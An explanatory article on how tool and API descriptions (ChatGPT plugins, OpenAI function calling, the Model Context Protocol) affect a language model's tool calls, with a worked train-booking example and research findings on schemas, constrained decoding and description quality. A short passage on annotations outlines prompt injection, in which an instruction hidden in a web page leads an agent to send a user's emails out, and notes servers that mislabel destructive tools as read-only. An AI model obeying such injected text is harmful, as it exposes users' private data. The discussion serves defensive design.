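# How Tool and API Descriptions Shape a Language Model's Multi-Step Tool Use, Error Recovery and Backtracking

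## How a language model calls a program it knows only from a description

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Tool use lets the model operate other software, for instance to search a database, book a ticket or edit a file. A tool is a function outside the model that can be run at the model's request. In 2023 developers often called tools plugins. Many tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program offers to others.

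The model learns about a tool from a tool specification, which contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a machine-checkable schema that states the names, types and permitted forms of the inputs. The model can use a tool that wasn't in its training data after reading the specification at the start of a conversation, roughly as a programmer learns an unfamiliar library from its documentation. For most tools, the specification is the only information the model has about the tool when it chooses its first call, and much of the information it has when a call fails.

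### The call loop

At the launch of its plugins, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described the basic limitation. A language model by itself can only emit text, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, and if that text contains instructions, some other process has to follow them. That other process is the client, the program around the model. Model and client work in a loop:

1. The client sends the model the tool specifications together with the user's request. These become part of the context, which is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output.
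2. The model writes either an answer or a call. A call is a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the values for its inputs.
3. If the model has written a call, the client runs the tool with those arguments.
4. The client adds the result to the conversation, usually as text, and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model continues from the longer text, with another call or with an answer for the user.

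OpenAI's current guide to function calling, its name for tool use, illustrates the loop with a question about the weather in Paris. The model writes a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The developer's code looks up the weather and returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model writes a sentence reporting it. In a longer task, the model and the code repeat the call and the result as many times as needed. An agent is a model and a client that work this way until a task ends, and a trajectory is the full sequence of calls, results and messages in one attempt.

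According to *How tool use works*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, each new request repeats the original messages and adds the model's last response and the tool results. The model therefore works from a written record of what it has done so far. Because one response may contain several calls, each call carries an identifier that the client uses to match results to calls, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The client continues this loop as long as the model stops to use a tool, and leaves it when the model stops for another reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal.

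The model only writes the text of a call and executes nothing itself. This is easiest to see in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because anyone can download them and look at their raw output. Developers posted the text of several calls in a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models. The model writes a header with the recipient, `functions.get_weather`, then a marker for the input format, then the arguments, `{"location": "Tokyo"}`, and finally a marker that ends the call. One developer noticed that a configuration file omitted this last marker from the list of signals that stop generation. With that setting, the model kept writing after its call and "kind of goes off the rails", as the developer put it. The software around the model determines whether generation stops until a real result arrives.

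The model also cannot inspect the tool. Anthropic writes that Claude receives the schema and the result that the developer returns, but never the implementation. The model can judge the world state, meaning the condition of the systems that the tools act on, such as bookings, files and balances, only from the results of its calls. If a seat sells out between two calls, the context still lists it as free, and the model can find out only by making another call. If a tool returns a success message for an action that failed, the model sees only that message.

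Two arrangements differ slightly from the one described above. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, so the developer's program takes no part in the loop, though the model still only writes requests. For a few common jobs, such as shell commands and text editing, Anthropic also publishes fixed schemas and has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use them, so the specification is not the model's only source of knowledge about these tools. The company reports that Claude calls them more reliably, and recovers from errors more gracefully, than it does with a custom tool for the same job, but gives no figures with that claim. According to Anthropic, most traffic still involves tools that developers define themselves, which the model knows only from their descriptions.

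### From specification to prompt text

A client stores specifications as structured data, but the model takes in a single run of text, so software has to convert the specifications into text. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 are a good example because developers could read the converted text.

The developer of a ChatGPT plugin published two files. The first, a short manifest, gave one name and description for people and another for the model. In OpenAI's sample, a to-do manager, users read "Manages your TODOs!" and the model read "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The manifest linked to the second file, which listed each operation with its parameters and possible responses in OpenAPI, a standard format for documenting web APIs. When a user started a conversation with the plugin switched on, ChatGPT placed the plugin's documentation in the model's context. This text was "invisible to end users",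 according to OpenAI's instructions to developers, as a poster quoted them in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from*.

ChatGPT's developer tools displayed it, however. In the thread *Plugin Devtool Prompt for ChatGPT explained*, a puzzled developer posted the text that OpenAI's starter plugin had been converted into. Without its comment lines, one operation was `type getTodos = (_: { username: string }) => any`. This is pseudo-code in the style of TypeScript, a programming language that labels each value with its type. Here, `getTodos` takes one piece of text, a user name, and returns a value of any type. The descriptions from the OpenAPI file appeared as comments above the operation and its parameter.

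A developer who signs himself Brian worked out the rules of the conversion with a simple test, described in his full write-up. He filled the fields of both files with labels in capitals that named the field, such as PATH_GET_DESCRIPTION, and checked which labels appeared in the displayed prompt. The prompt included the manifest's name and description for the model, each operation's description (or its shorter summary, if the description was missing), and the descriptions and default values of the inputs. His OpenAPI file also described the successful response, the error response and the fields of each, but the pseudo-code reduced all of it to `any`.

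In *How are the ai-plugin.json and OpenAPI spec converted*, another developer said he had hoped ChatGPT used the response descriptions. Brian replied that they were "definitely not" in the prompt on display, but that he could not rule out some other use. His test also seems to conflict with OpenAI's own walkthrough. *Difference between description for model and the openapi info plugin* reports that the walkthrough told developers ChatGPT used the general description at the top of the OpenAPI file to decide whether a plugin was relevant. Brian had put a label in that description too, and it is missing from his printed result. These findings come from one person and one display, but the starter plugin has the same `any` in the same place. A developer could fully document a response in the proper part of the file, and the model would still make its first call without that information.

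The day after the launch, the programmer Simon Willison built a plugin for Datasette, his open-source project that publishes databases on the web and accepts queries in SQL, the standard database language. Willison (2023) prints the plugin's complete specification, an OpenAPI file and a manifest, in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data*. The OpenAPI file, whose first version ChatGPT wrote, has a single operation with two inputs, the text of a query and an output format with "array" as its only permitted value. The description in the manifest contains an instruction to use SQLite, the dialect of SQL that Datasette runs on. It doesn't name any of the database's tables or columns, but it gives the queries that will list them.

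Willison then asked which plugins for Datasette were the most popular. ChatGPT wrote a query for the five with the most stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, received five rows, the first with 84 stars, and turned them into a readable reply. In other attempts, ChatGPT kept trying PRAGMA statements, a family of commands that Datasette does not support, so Willison added a warning to the description, then a substitute query, then the warning again. He later suspected that ChatGPT had loaded his manifest only once and had not been reading the new versions, in which case the repeated warnings probably had no effect. This early example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change of wording has changed a model's behaviour.

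He also caught ChatGPT inventing answers it had just looked up, a couple of times, when a query returned a lot of text. He suspected, but did not test, that ChatGPT silently cut long results to fit its length limit and the model then made up the missing part. If he was right, the tool, the specification and the call were all correct, and the error arose because the client passed the model an incomplete result.

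According to OpenAI's current guide, the developer supplies each function's name, description and parameters, with the parameters written in JSON Schema. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and JSON Schema is a standard way of stating what a piece of JSON may contain. OpenAI then inserts these definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message, in a syntax on which it has trained the model. The definitions take up room in the context, and OpenAI bills them as input. They have no field for the form of the output, so OpenAI advises developers to explain in the description what the output represents. In a slightly older copy of the guide, OpenAI adds that developers should typically return results as a string, in any format they like, and that the model will interpret it.

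OpenAI has published the syntax that passage of the guide omits, at least for the gpt-oss models. Its guide to their prompt format dates from August 2025, and the sample prompt on its project page looks much like a plugin from 2023. In the sample, descriptions appear as comments, a choice between two units is written `"celsius" | "fahrenheit"`, and both functions return `any`. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without this format, so a client that renders the same specification differently may get worse calls from the same model.

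### From research prototypes to a shared protocol

OpenAI's plugins followed two research projects on tool use. ReAct, published by researchers at Princeton and Google in October 2022, prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, reading the result of each action before going on. Toolformer, published by Meta in February 2023, trained a model to use tools. The model inserted trial calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, then trained the model further on the text with those calls. Toolformer thus learned a handful of particular tools. OpenAI's plugins, launched with twelve outside companies on 23 March 2023, seemed to work without such training. In *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*, Rickard guessed from the outside that OpenAI had probably not tuned the model on specific tools, and pointed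 out that OpenAI could therefore add new ones without extra effort.

Function calling followed on 13 June 2023 and opened the mechanism to any developer's own program. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced two models trained to detect when a request needed a function and to answer with arguments in the right form. Willison, in *Function calling and other API updates*, called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. But each model provider had its own format, and a developer offering one service to several AI products had to write a connector for each. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025.

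The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification standardises the messages between the client and a server, which is the program that offers the tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the available tools, each with a name, an input schema in JSON Schema and, usually, a description. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The client and the model's provider decide how to turn the list into prompt text. Servers should return tools in the same order every time, partly because the list ends up in the prompt, and a provider can reuse its earlier processing of an identical prompt.

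A revision of 28 July 2026 made the protocol stateless. It removed the opening handshake between client and server, and the sessions that let a server remember earlier calls from the same client. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run. A server that needs to connect one call with the next should return an identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The maintainers found this better than hidden session state because "the model can see the handle" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

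### An example: booking a train

The train service below is invented. It offers four tools, and these are their complete specifications, with the field names that MCP uses:

```json
[
  {
    "name": "search_trains",
    "description": "List trains between two stations on one day. Returns train_id, departure time, arrival time and price in euros for each train.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
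      "properties": {
        "from": {"type": "string", "description": "Departure station"},
        "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Arrival station"},
        "date": {"type": "string", "description": "Day of travel, YYYY-MM-DD"}
      },
      "required": ["from", "to", "date"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "hold_seat",
    "description": "Reserve one seat for 15 minutes without payment. Returns a hold_id.",
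    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "train_id": {"type": "string", "description": "A train_id from search_trains"}
      },
      "required": ["train_id"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "pay",
    "description": "Charge the customer's saved card for a held seat and issue the ticket.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "hold_id": {"type": "string", "description": "A hold_id from hold_seat"}
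      },
      "required": ["hold_id"]
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "cancel_hold",
    "description": "Release a held seat before payment.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "hold_id": {"type": "string", "description": "A hold_id from hold_seat"}
      },
      "required": ["hold_id"]
    }
  }
]
```

In the pseudo-code style of the plugins, the second tool would reach the model like this:

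```
// Reserve one seat for 15 minutes without payment. Returns a hold_id.
type hold_seat = (_: {
// A train_id from search_trains
train_id: string,
}) => any;
```

The return type is `any`, so "Returns a hold_id" in the description is the only part of this block that shows the function returns a `hold_id`.

Suppose a user wants the cheapest train from Lyon to Turin on 12 March 2027 that arrives before noon. A successful trajectory has three calls and a closing message:

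| Step | What the model writes | What the client returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_trains` with `{"from": "Lyon", "to": "Turin", "date": "2027-03-12"}` | T481, 06:40 to 10:35, €42; T517, 07:50 to 11:45, €35; T533, 12:10 to 16:00, €29 |
| 2 | `hold_seat` with `{"train_id": "T517"}` | `{"hold_id": "H7302"}` |
| 3 | `pay` with `{"hold_id": "H7302"}` | `{"ticket": "K90412", "charged": 35}` |
| 4 | A message to the user with the train, the price and the ticket number | Nothing; the loop ends |

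The model can infer this order even though no specification states it explicitly, because `pay` needs a `hold_id`, which only `hold_seat` supplies, and `hold_seat` needs a `train_id` from the search. It chooses T517 based on the user's request and the first result, because T533, though cheaper, arrives at four in the afternoon.

The calls also differ in their effects. The search changes nothing. The hold takes a seat off sale for 15 minutes, and `cancel_hold` can release it sooner. The payment transfers money and issues a ticket, and the service has no refund tool.

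## What a tool specification tells the model and what it leaves out

The four train tools have only a name, a description and an input schema, but MCP allows more than that. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the chapter of the standard on this subject, defines these fields among others:

- `name`: the identifier that the model writes in a call. No two tools on one server should share it.
- `title`: an optional name for people to read on screen.
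- `description`: an account in ordinary language of what the tool does.
- `inputSchema`: the names, types and permitted forms of the arguments, in JSON Schema.
- `outputSchema`: optional; the form of the result, also in JSON Schema.
- `annotations`: optional hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data.

Software can check a call against the input schema before the tool runs and a result against the output schema afterwards, but it has no comparable way to check against a description, even one inside a schema. In `search_trains`, the `date` input has the type "string" and the description "Day of travel, YYYY-MM-DD". The software checks only the type, so it accepts "next Friday". The developer can enforce the format by adding the pattern `^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$`, which accepts only digits and hyphens in the right places.

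An MCP server that publishes an output schema must return results that fit it, and the client should check that they do. An output schema for `hold_seat` could require a `hold_id` in every result. OpenAI's function definitions have no field for an output schema, so a client that offers an MCP tool to an OpenAI model has to copy the schema's information into the tool's description.

### Behaviour hints

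MCP added the annotations in March 2025. Apart from a display title, they consist of four yes-or-no hints, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explained on its blog a year later:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client can do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | True | Show a warning first |
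| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Examine the result for untrusted content |

The hints mainly help the client decide whether to ask the user before a call. With accurate hints, a client could run `search_trains` without asking and request confirmation before `pay`. The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data. Many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

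None of the four hints shows whether anyone can undo a tool's effect, which a user would want to know. The destructive hint separates changes that destroy something from changes that only add something. A payment adds a charge and a ticket, so a developer could honestly mark `pay` as non-destructive, even though the train service has no tool that returns the money.

A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it as read-only when it deletes the user's files. The standard therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and *MCP TypeScript SDK*, Model Context Protocol's reference for one of its programming kits, tells clients never to base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust.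 The maintainers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. This works best for a company that runs its own servers. A guarantee has to come from something that enforces it, such as a sandbox or network controls.

A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless by itself. If the same agent can read web pages and send messages, an attacker can hide an instruction in a page and get the model to send the emails out. According to Model Context Protocol, six proposals to change the annotations were open by July 2026, and some of the earlier ones would help clients spot such combinations.

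### What a schema can guarantee

A client can reject a call that breaks the input schema, and many providers can also stop the model from writing such a call. In OpenAI's strict mode, calls reliably follow the schema; without it, following the schema is only "best effort". The underlying technique is constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use it in their structured output modes, compiling the schema into a grammar that limits what the model may write next.

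A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe how constrained decoding changes this step:

1. The software passes the text so far and the list of all *n* tokens to a checker.
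2. For each token, the checker tests whether the text would still satisfy the constraints with that token added.
3. The checker returns a mask, which has a 1 for every token that passes and a 0 for every token that fails.
4. The software sets the probability of the failed tokens to zero and picks from the rest.

If the model gives token *j* the probability p_j and the mask entry is m_j, the new probability is `m_j p_j / (m_1 p_1 + … + m_n p_n)`. The permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities. Suppose `date` has the pattern given above and the model has written `"date": "2027-`. The checker rules out "March" and allows "03", but it also allows "04", even if the user asked for March.

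Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, according to *ExtractBench*. OpenAI's strict mode requires the developer to forbid extra fields and to list every field as required. Fields that are meant to be optional can allow a null value.

Within these limits, a well-designed schema can exclude some mistakes altogether. OpenAI gives the example of a function `toggle_light` with two inputs, `on` and `off`. The model can set both to true, which makes no sense. A single input with two permitted values removes the problem. Other mistakes are out of reach. All of these calls fit the train service's schemas, and all are wrong for the user who wants to go from Lyon to Turin on 12 March 2027 and arrive before noon:

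| Call | Mistake |
|---|---|
| `search_trains` from Lyon to Turin on 2025-03-12 | The date lies in the past |
| `search_trains` from Turin to Lyon on 2027-03-12 | The stations are the wrong way round |
| `hold_seat` with T533 | The train arrives at 16:00 |
| `pay` with H7302, twenty minutes after the hold | The hold has expired |

The server can catch the first and last of these errors when the call arrives, because it has the current date and its own bookings. In an almost identical example in the MCP standard, a tool rejects a departure date because it "must be in the future" and gives the current date. But the server can't detect the mistake in a trip from Turin to Lyon or a seat on T533, because those calls are wrong only in that they don't match the user's request, which the server doesn't receive.

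Experiments on constrained decoding fit this division. The technique helps a lot when a model often gets the format wrong. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), allowing only the names of existing tools and a few special options raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of selecting the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1% on one benchmark. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed calls every time on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. The schema constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

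*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with at most four billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four of the five broke the schema on between 7% and 21% of the tasks without constraints, and none did with them. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and the constraint fixed this. It didn't help Qwen3-0.6B on a task that needed one call to search the web and another to send an email. The model wrote only the search call, and the schema accepted a list with one call in it. Under one of the constraint programs, Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls, with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email. It received full marks because the scoring checked only that the arguments were present.

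Maninger and colleagues compared showing a specification to the model with enforcing it. Their models wrote JavaScript for 395 tasks with four real web APIs, including Google Calendar and Slack. When the models had to find the right operation themselves, relevant documentation in the prompt raised average correctness by 113%, constraints derived from the specification raised it by 209%, and both together raised it by 332%, though these are relative gains on low starting scores. When the code already named the operation, the documentation lowered correctness by 3% because it led models to add parameters that the task didn't need. The constraints still raised correctness by 143% in that setting. They also eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments.

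Constraints may also make a model less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps and that a rigid schema leaves it no good place to do so. *ExtractBench* reports that accuracy can fall in the providers' structured modes, though its tasks involve extracting data from documents, not calling tools. Chavan's figures show almost no sign of such a loss.

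### Which fields developers provide

Whatever the schema can't express has to come from the other fields, if it comes from the specification at all. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOCSCHISEL*, looked at what those fields contain. They collected the documentation of 24,955 tools from 14 research datasets, and three of them independently listed the kinds of information in it and then agreed on common names. They ended up with 17 kinds of field:

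| Field | Datasets that include it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Tool name; description of function | 14 |
| Input name; input type | 13 |
| Input description | 12 |
| Mark for required inputs | 10 |
| Mark for optional inputs | 7 |
| Task domain | 6 |
| Output description; output type; code of the tool | 5 |
| Output name; usage example; response template | 4 |
| Default input values | 3 |
| Usage guidance; invocation constraints | 2 |

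Most datasets thus describe what a tool does and how to write a call. Few describe what the call will return, and only two include advice on using the tool or the conditions under which a call is allowed. These missing fields matter most in multi-step tasks, where the model must determine whether one call's result will supply the next call's input.

The survey counts each dataset once, although ToolLLM contributes 16,464 tools and another dataset contributes 13. The datasets are also research collections, which may differ from what companies publish. A description can also include a field but fill it in poorly. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, used a language model to grade the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. The model rated 56% as failing to state the tool's purpose clearly, and unstated limitations and missing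 usage guidelines were among the most common faults. Adding fields does not always help. When Lu and colleagues added or removed a single field, task success changed by 6.34 percentage points on average, and the direction often depended on the model and the task.

### Specifications written for programmers

One likely reason for these gaps is that many tools began as web APIs, with documentation written for programmers. REST is the usual style of web API, in which a program sends a request such as GET or DELETE to an address. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 official MCP servers and was able to list the tools of 114. Of these, 88.6% relied on the company's REST API for some or all of their tools, partly because the study included only companies with a public REST API. Stronger evidence is that, of the 87 servers that relied on REST entirely, 92% simply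 passed each call to the API and returned the answer.

Developers chose which operations to offer. Among 42 servers with a published OpenAPI file, the median server exposed 19% of the available operations. GitHub's API has more than 600 operations, but its MCP server has 51 tools. Developers favoured operations that read or list data and mostly left out deprecated operations, deletions, and anything to do with logins, permissions and user accounts.

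They rarely restructured the operations they kept. About 90% of the tools corresponded to exactly one operation, even though OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that always run in sequence. GitHub's `search_repositories` is typical. It keeps the types and permitted values of the API's inputs, and mainly differs by renaming `q` to the clearer `query`. It also has a one-sentence description and a read-only hint.

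The researchers then tested whether software could do the whole conversion. Their generator turned every operation in 77 OpenAPI files into a tool, and they tried out 2,190 of the tools. 76% worked. The failures came from five kinds of defect in the files:

- Eight APIs had missing or incorrect authentication details.
- Seven had a broken or incomplete server address.
- Five needed headers or token prefixes that the file didn't mention. Notion, for example, requires a header with a version number.
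- Two had individual operations that the file wrongly marked as public.
- One, GitLab, declared an identifier as a whole number when the service expected text.

A single defect could disable an entire API, as it did with GitHub's, where all 81 tools failed. A repair program that compared the files with the companies' documentation fixed all 81 GitHub tools and raised the success rate to 94.2%, but it also broke ten tools that had worked before.

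This is good evidence that existing specifications can produce tools that run, but much weaker evidence that models can use those tools well. In the tests, the prompt named the tool and supplied valid inputs, so the model didn't have to work out from the description which tool to call, or when.

### Preconditions and effects

To decide when to call a tool, a model needs the tool's preconditions (what must be true before the call) and its effects (what the call changes). For `pay`, the precondition is an unexpired hold, and the effects are a charge and a ticket. The schema covers only part of this, since it requires a `hold_id` but accepts any string.

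The idea comes from research on automated planning. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, described each action by its preconditions and effects, and the planning language PDDL later standardised this. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its contract for a tool lists the information the tool requires and produces, along with a risk label and an optional cost. For `hold_seat`, the contract would require a `train_id` and produce a `hold_id`. A client with these contracts can work out which tool the task needs next and show the model only that one.

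Writing contracts by hand is laborious, so Babu and Iyer had language models infer them. They used 100 invented tools for calendars, email and files, together with distractors, and compared the inferred contracts with correct ones. In this table, each row gives the models more evidence in addition to that in the row above. The first two scores combine the share of listed items that were correct with the share of correct items that were listed, and a perfect score is 1.

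| Evidence the model received | Preconditions | Effects | Contract exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| Input and output schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Short documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |

The schema almost solved the problem of preconditions, because required inputs are a good guide to what a tool needs. Effects got slightly worse as the models read more. The researchers give the example of a calendar search. Several models inferred that it produces a list of events, which is what a person would say. But the next tool needs an event's identifier, and the contract has to list that. (The description of `search_trains` avoids this trap by mentioning the `train_id`.)

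Execution traces, which record the state before and after a call, made up for this. With both documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects. The researchers also checked 283 steps of known solutions. Contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from schemas or documentation alone would have shown the model the right next tool in 84.1% of these steps, while contracts from traces would have done so in all of them.

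Four models attempted 102 tasks and succeeded on 77.5% of them when shown all 100 tools. When the inferred contracts were used to select which tool they saw, they succeeded on 98.0%, close to the 99.0% with correct contracts, and used about a tenth of the tokens. With a simpler filter that showed five tools with matching keywords, they succeeded on 62.0%, worse than with no filter.

The 98% needs careful interpretation because the filter showed the models one tool at a time, which made most of the decisions for them. The traces also came mainly from successful runs in the same artificial benchmark, where the tools returned prepared results. Records from real use would be less complete. The contracts list only what a call produces, whereas STRIPS could also record what an action removes, so they cannot show that the old `hold_id` is useless after `cancel_hold`. The comparison between 84.1%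 and 100% is more useful because it shows that fairly complete documentation can still omit a fact that the next step depends on.

### The description as specification and instruction

MCP defines the description as a statement about the tool, a "human-readable description of functionality". OpenAI defines its field for the same text as "details on when and how to use the function", which is closer to advice for the model. Hasan and colleagues argue that a description is both a "requirement-like specification" and a "prompt-like instruction". Willison had already mixed the two in his 2023 Datasette manifest, where he described a database and told ChatGPT which dialect of SQL to write.

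Hasan and colleagues seem to be right on this point, as a small change to the train service illustrates. Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the description of `search_trains`: "Use this tool first for any question about travel between cities." The client also offers a tool called `search_buses`, and the user asks for the cheapest way from Lyon to Turin. The description is still accurate, because the new sentence makes no claim about what the tool does. But a model that follows it will search for trains first, and may answer with a train fare without looking for a cheaper bus. The description can therefore be an accurate specification and still be a bad instruction.

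A single sentence can play both roles, though. "Covers every operator and updates prices each minute" states a fact, but it could also make the model prefer the tool. "Returns a hold_id" states a fact that helps the model put its calls in order. Some instructions are useful too. "Call only after the user has agreed to the price" would improve `pay`, and 12 of the 14 datasets lack this kind of guidance. Removing all instructions from descriptions would remove some of the most useful text along with the self-serving instructions that a developer who wants more calls has a reason to write.

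Checking whether a description works as an instruction therefore requires knowing not only the tool's code but also what the user wants and which other tools are available. The provider of an MCP tool usually knows neither of the last two, while the agent's developer at least knows the other tools. OpenAI also advises using the system prompt to explain when and when not to use each function. The agent's developer normally writes that prompt, which may be a good reason to follow this advice.

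## How the wording of a description changes what the model does

A model's calls can depend on a few words in a tool's description. Hasan and colleagues imagine a team at a financial company that connects a model to a real, popular MCP server for Yahoo Finance. The server's `get_historical_stock_prices` tool has an input called `period`, which takes values such as "1mo" for one month and "10y" for ten years. The description also includes "Either Use period parameter or use start and end", but it doesn't list a start or an end among the inputs or give a format for them.

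When a user asks what happened around last March, the model chooses a period long enough to include that month and receives several years of prices. These all go into the context, which makes the answer slow and expensive. The team then switches to a modified copy of the server whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` in yyyy-mm-dd format, and the model now requests only the dates it needs.

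The copy changes more than the wording, though. Its description no longer lists `period`, so nothing in it prompts the model to make the broad request. If the original server didn't accept dates, no model could have requested March alone. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the tool fixed and change only the text.

### How common defects are

Hasan and colleagues graded their 856 tool descriptions on six points: the tool's purpose, guidelines for using it, its limitations, the explanation of its inputs, examples, and overall completeness. They drew these points from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources of advice. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on each point, and an average below 3 on any point counted as a defect. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions.

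| Defect | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Limitations not stated | 89.8% |
| Usage guidelines missing | 89.3% |
| Inputs poorly explained | 84.3% |
| Too short or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples missing or poor | 77.9% |
| Purpose unclear | 56.0% |

Official servers did no better overall than those from volunteers. PayPal's official server, for instance, describes its `create_invoice` tool only as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The 97.1% figure counts every description that failed on at least one point. It shows that few descriptions are complete, which is a weaker finding than showing that nearly all of them mislead a model.

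The graders also didn't see the tools' code, so a clear but false description could score well. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for false descriptions by having a model compare each description with the code behind it. In 10,831 MCP servers, the study counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave an input the wrong meaning, 572 in which it described behaviour that the code didn't have, and 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns. The most common defect was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, but a name like `read_file` causes trouble only when a client connects to two servers that both use it. Both studies used language models as judges, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

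Wang and colleagues then tested whether such defects affect a model's choice of tool. For ten types of server, they wrote better and worse descriptions of the same code. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers, so that only the descriptions could guide the model, and sent GPT-4o mini 1,000 requests.

| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear function and conditions for use | 17.8% | 6.2% |
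| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The wording of the request mattered too. With brief requests such as "Read file", a clear statement of the tool's function made the biggest difference, 14.2 percentage points. Completeness mattered more as requests became more detailed.

The model couldn't see the tools' code, so it couldn't tell which descriptions were accurate. It probably chose the accurately described tools because their descriptions were more precise about inputs and limits, and equally precise but false descriptions might have worked just as well. The experiment also ended once the model had chosen a tool, so it doesn't show whether better descriptions led to more finished tasks.

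### Rewriting descriptions in full

Hasan and colleagues measured task completion. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, navigation and web search. A model can't reliably invent correct examples or guess where a tool fails, so the researchers also ran the tools and recorded at least one successful and one unsuccessful attempt for each. GPT-4.1 mini used these records to add examples and limitations to the descriptions. The typical description's score rose from between 1 and 2 to nearly 5 on the researchers' own scale.

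Four models then attempted the tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved, original descriptions | Tasks solved, rewritten | Average steps, original | Average steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of four models and six areas, fell in four and stayed the same in six. The researchers couldn't complete the remaining one. The largest gain was in finance, where Qwen3-Coder's success rate rose from 40.0% to 72.5%.

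These figures have a serious weakness. To save money, Hasan and colleagues ran the first three models only with the new descriptions, and took the scores for the original descriptions from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe. Any other difference between the two set-ups could therefore have affected the comparison. They changed at least the search server, because the original allowed only 250 free queries a month. All four declines occurred in these three models. Two were in web search, including the largest, a nine-point fall for GLM-4.5, and the new server may have caused them. But differences in set-up could equally have caused the gains.

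Qwen3-Next was the only model that the same team ran with both the original and the rewritten descriptions. It solved 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the rewritten ones, a statistically significant difference. This is the study's best evidence that rewriting helps, but it supports only a moderate rewrite. The model received a shorter version, with just the purpose, guidelines and limitations, because the full text would have overloaded its context. The evidence for the full version is weaker.

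The number of steps rose by 54% to 102% for the three models with full rewrites and fell by about a quarter for Qwen3-Next. Extra steps can help. In one navigation task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of nine and passed ten of the 11 checks instead of eight, though it still failed the task because the benchmark requires all 11. Each step also sends the descriptions to the model again, so extra steps multiply the cost of longer descriptions.

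### Which parts of a description help

A full rewrite changes every part of a description at once, so Hasan and colleagues reran five of the combinations with some parts left out to see which mattered. No selection of parts was best everywhere. GPT-4.1 solved 57.5% of the finance tasks with the full descriptions but 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines. In navigation, leaving out the same parts lowered its score from 31.0% to 20.0%.

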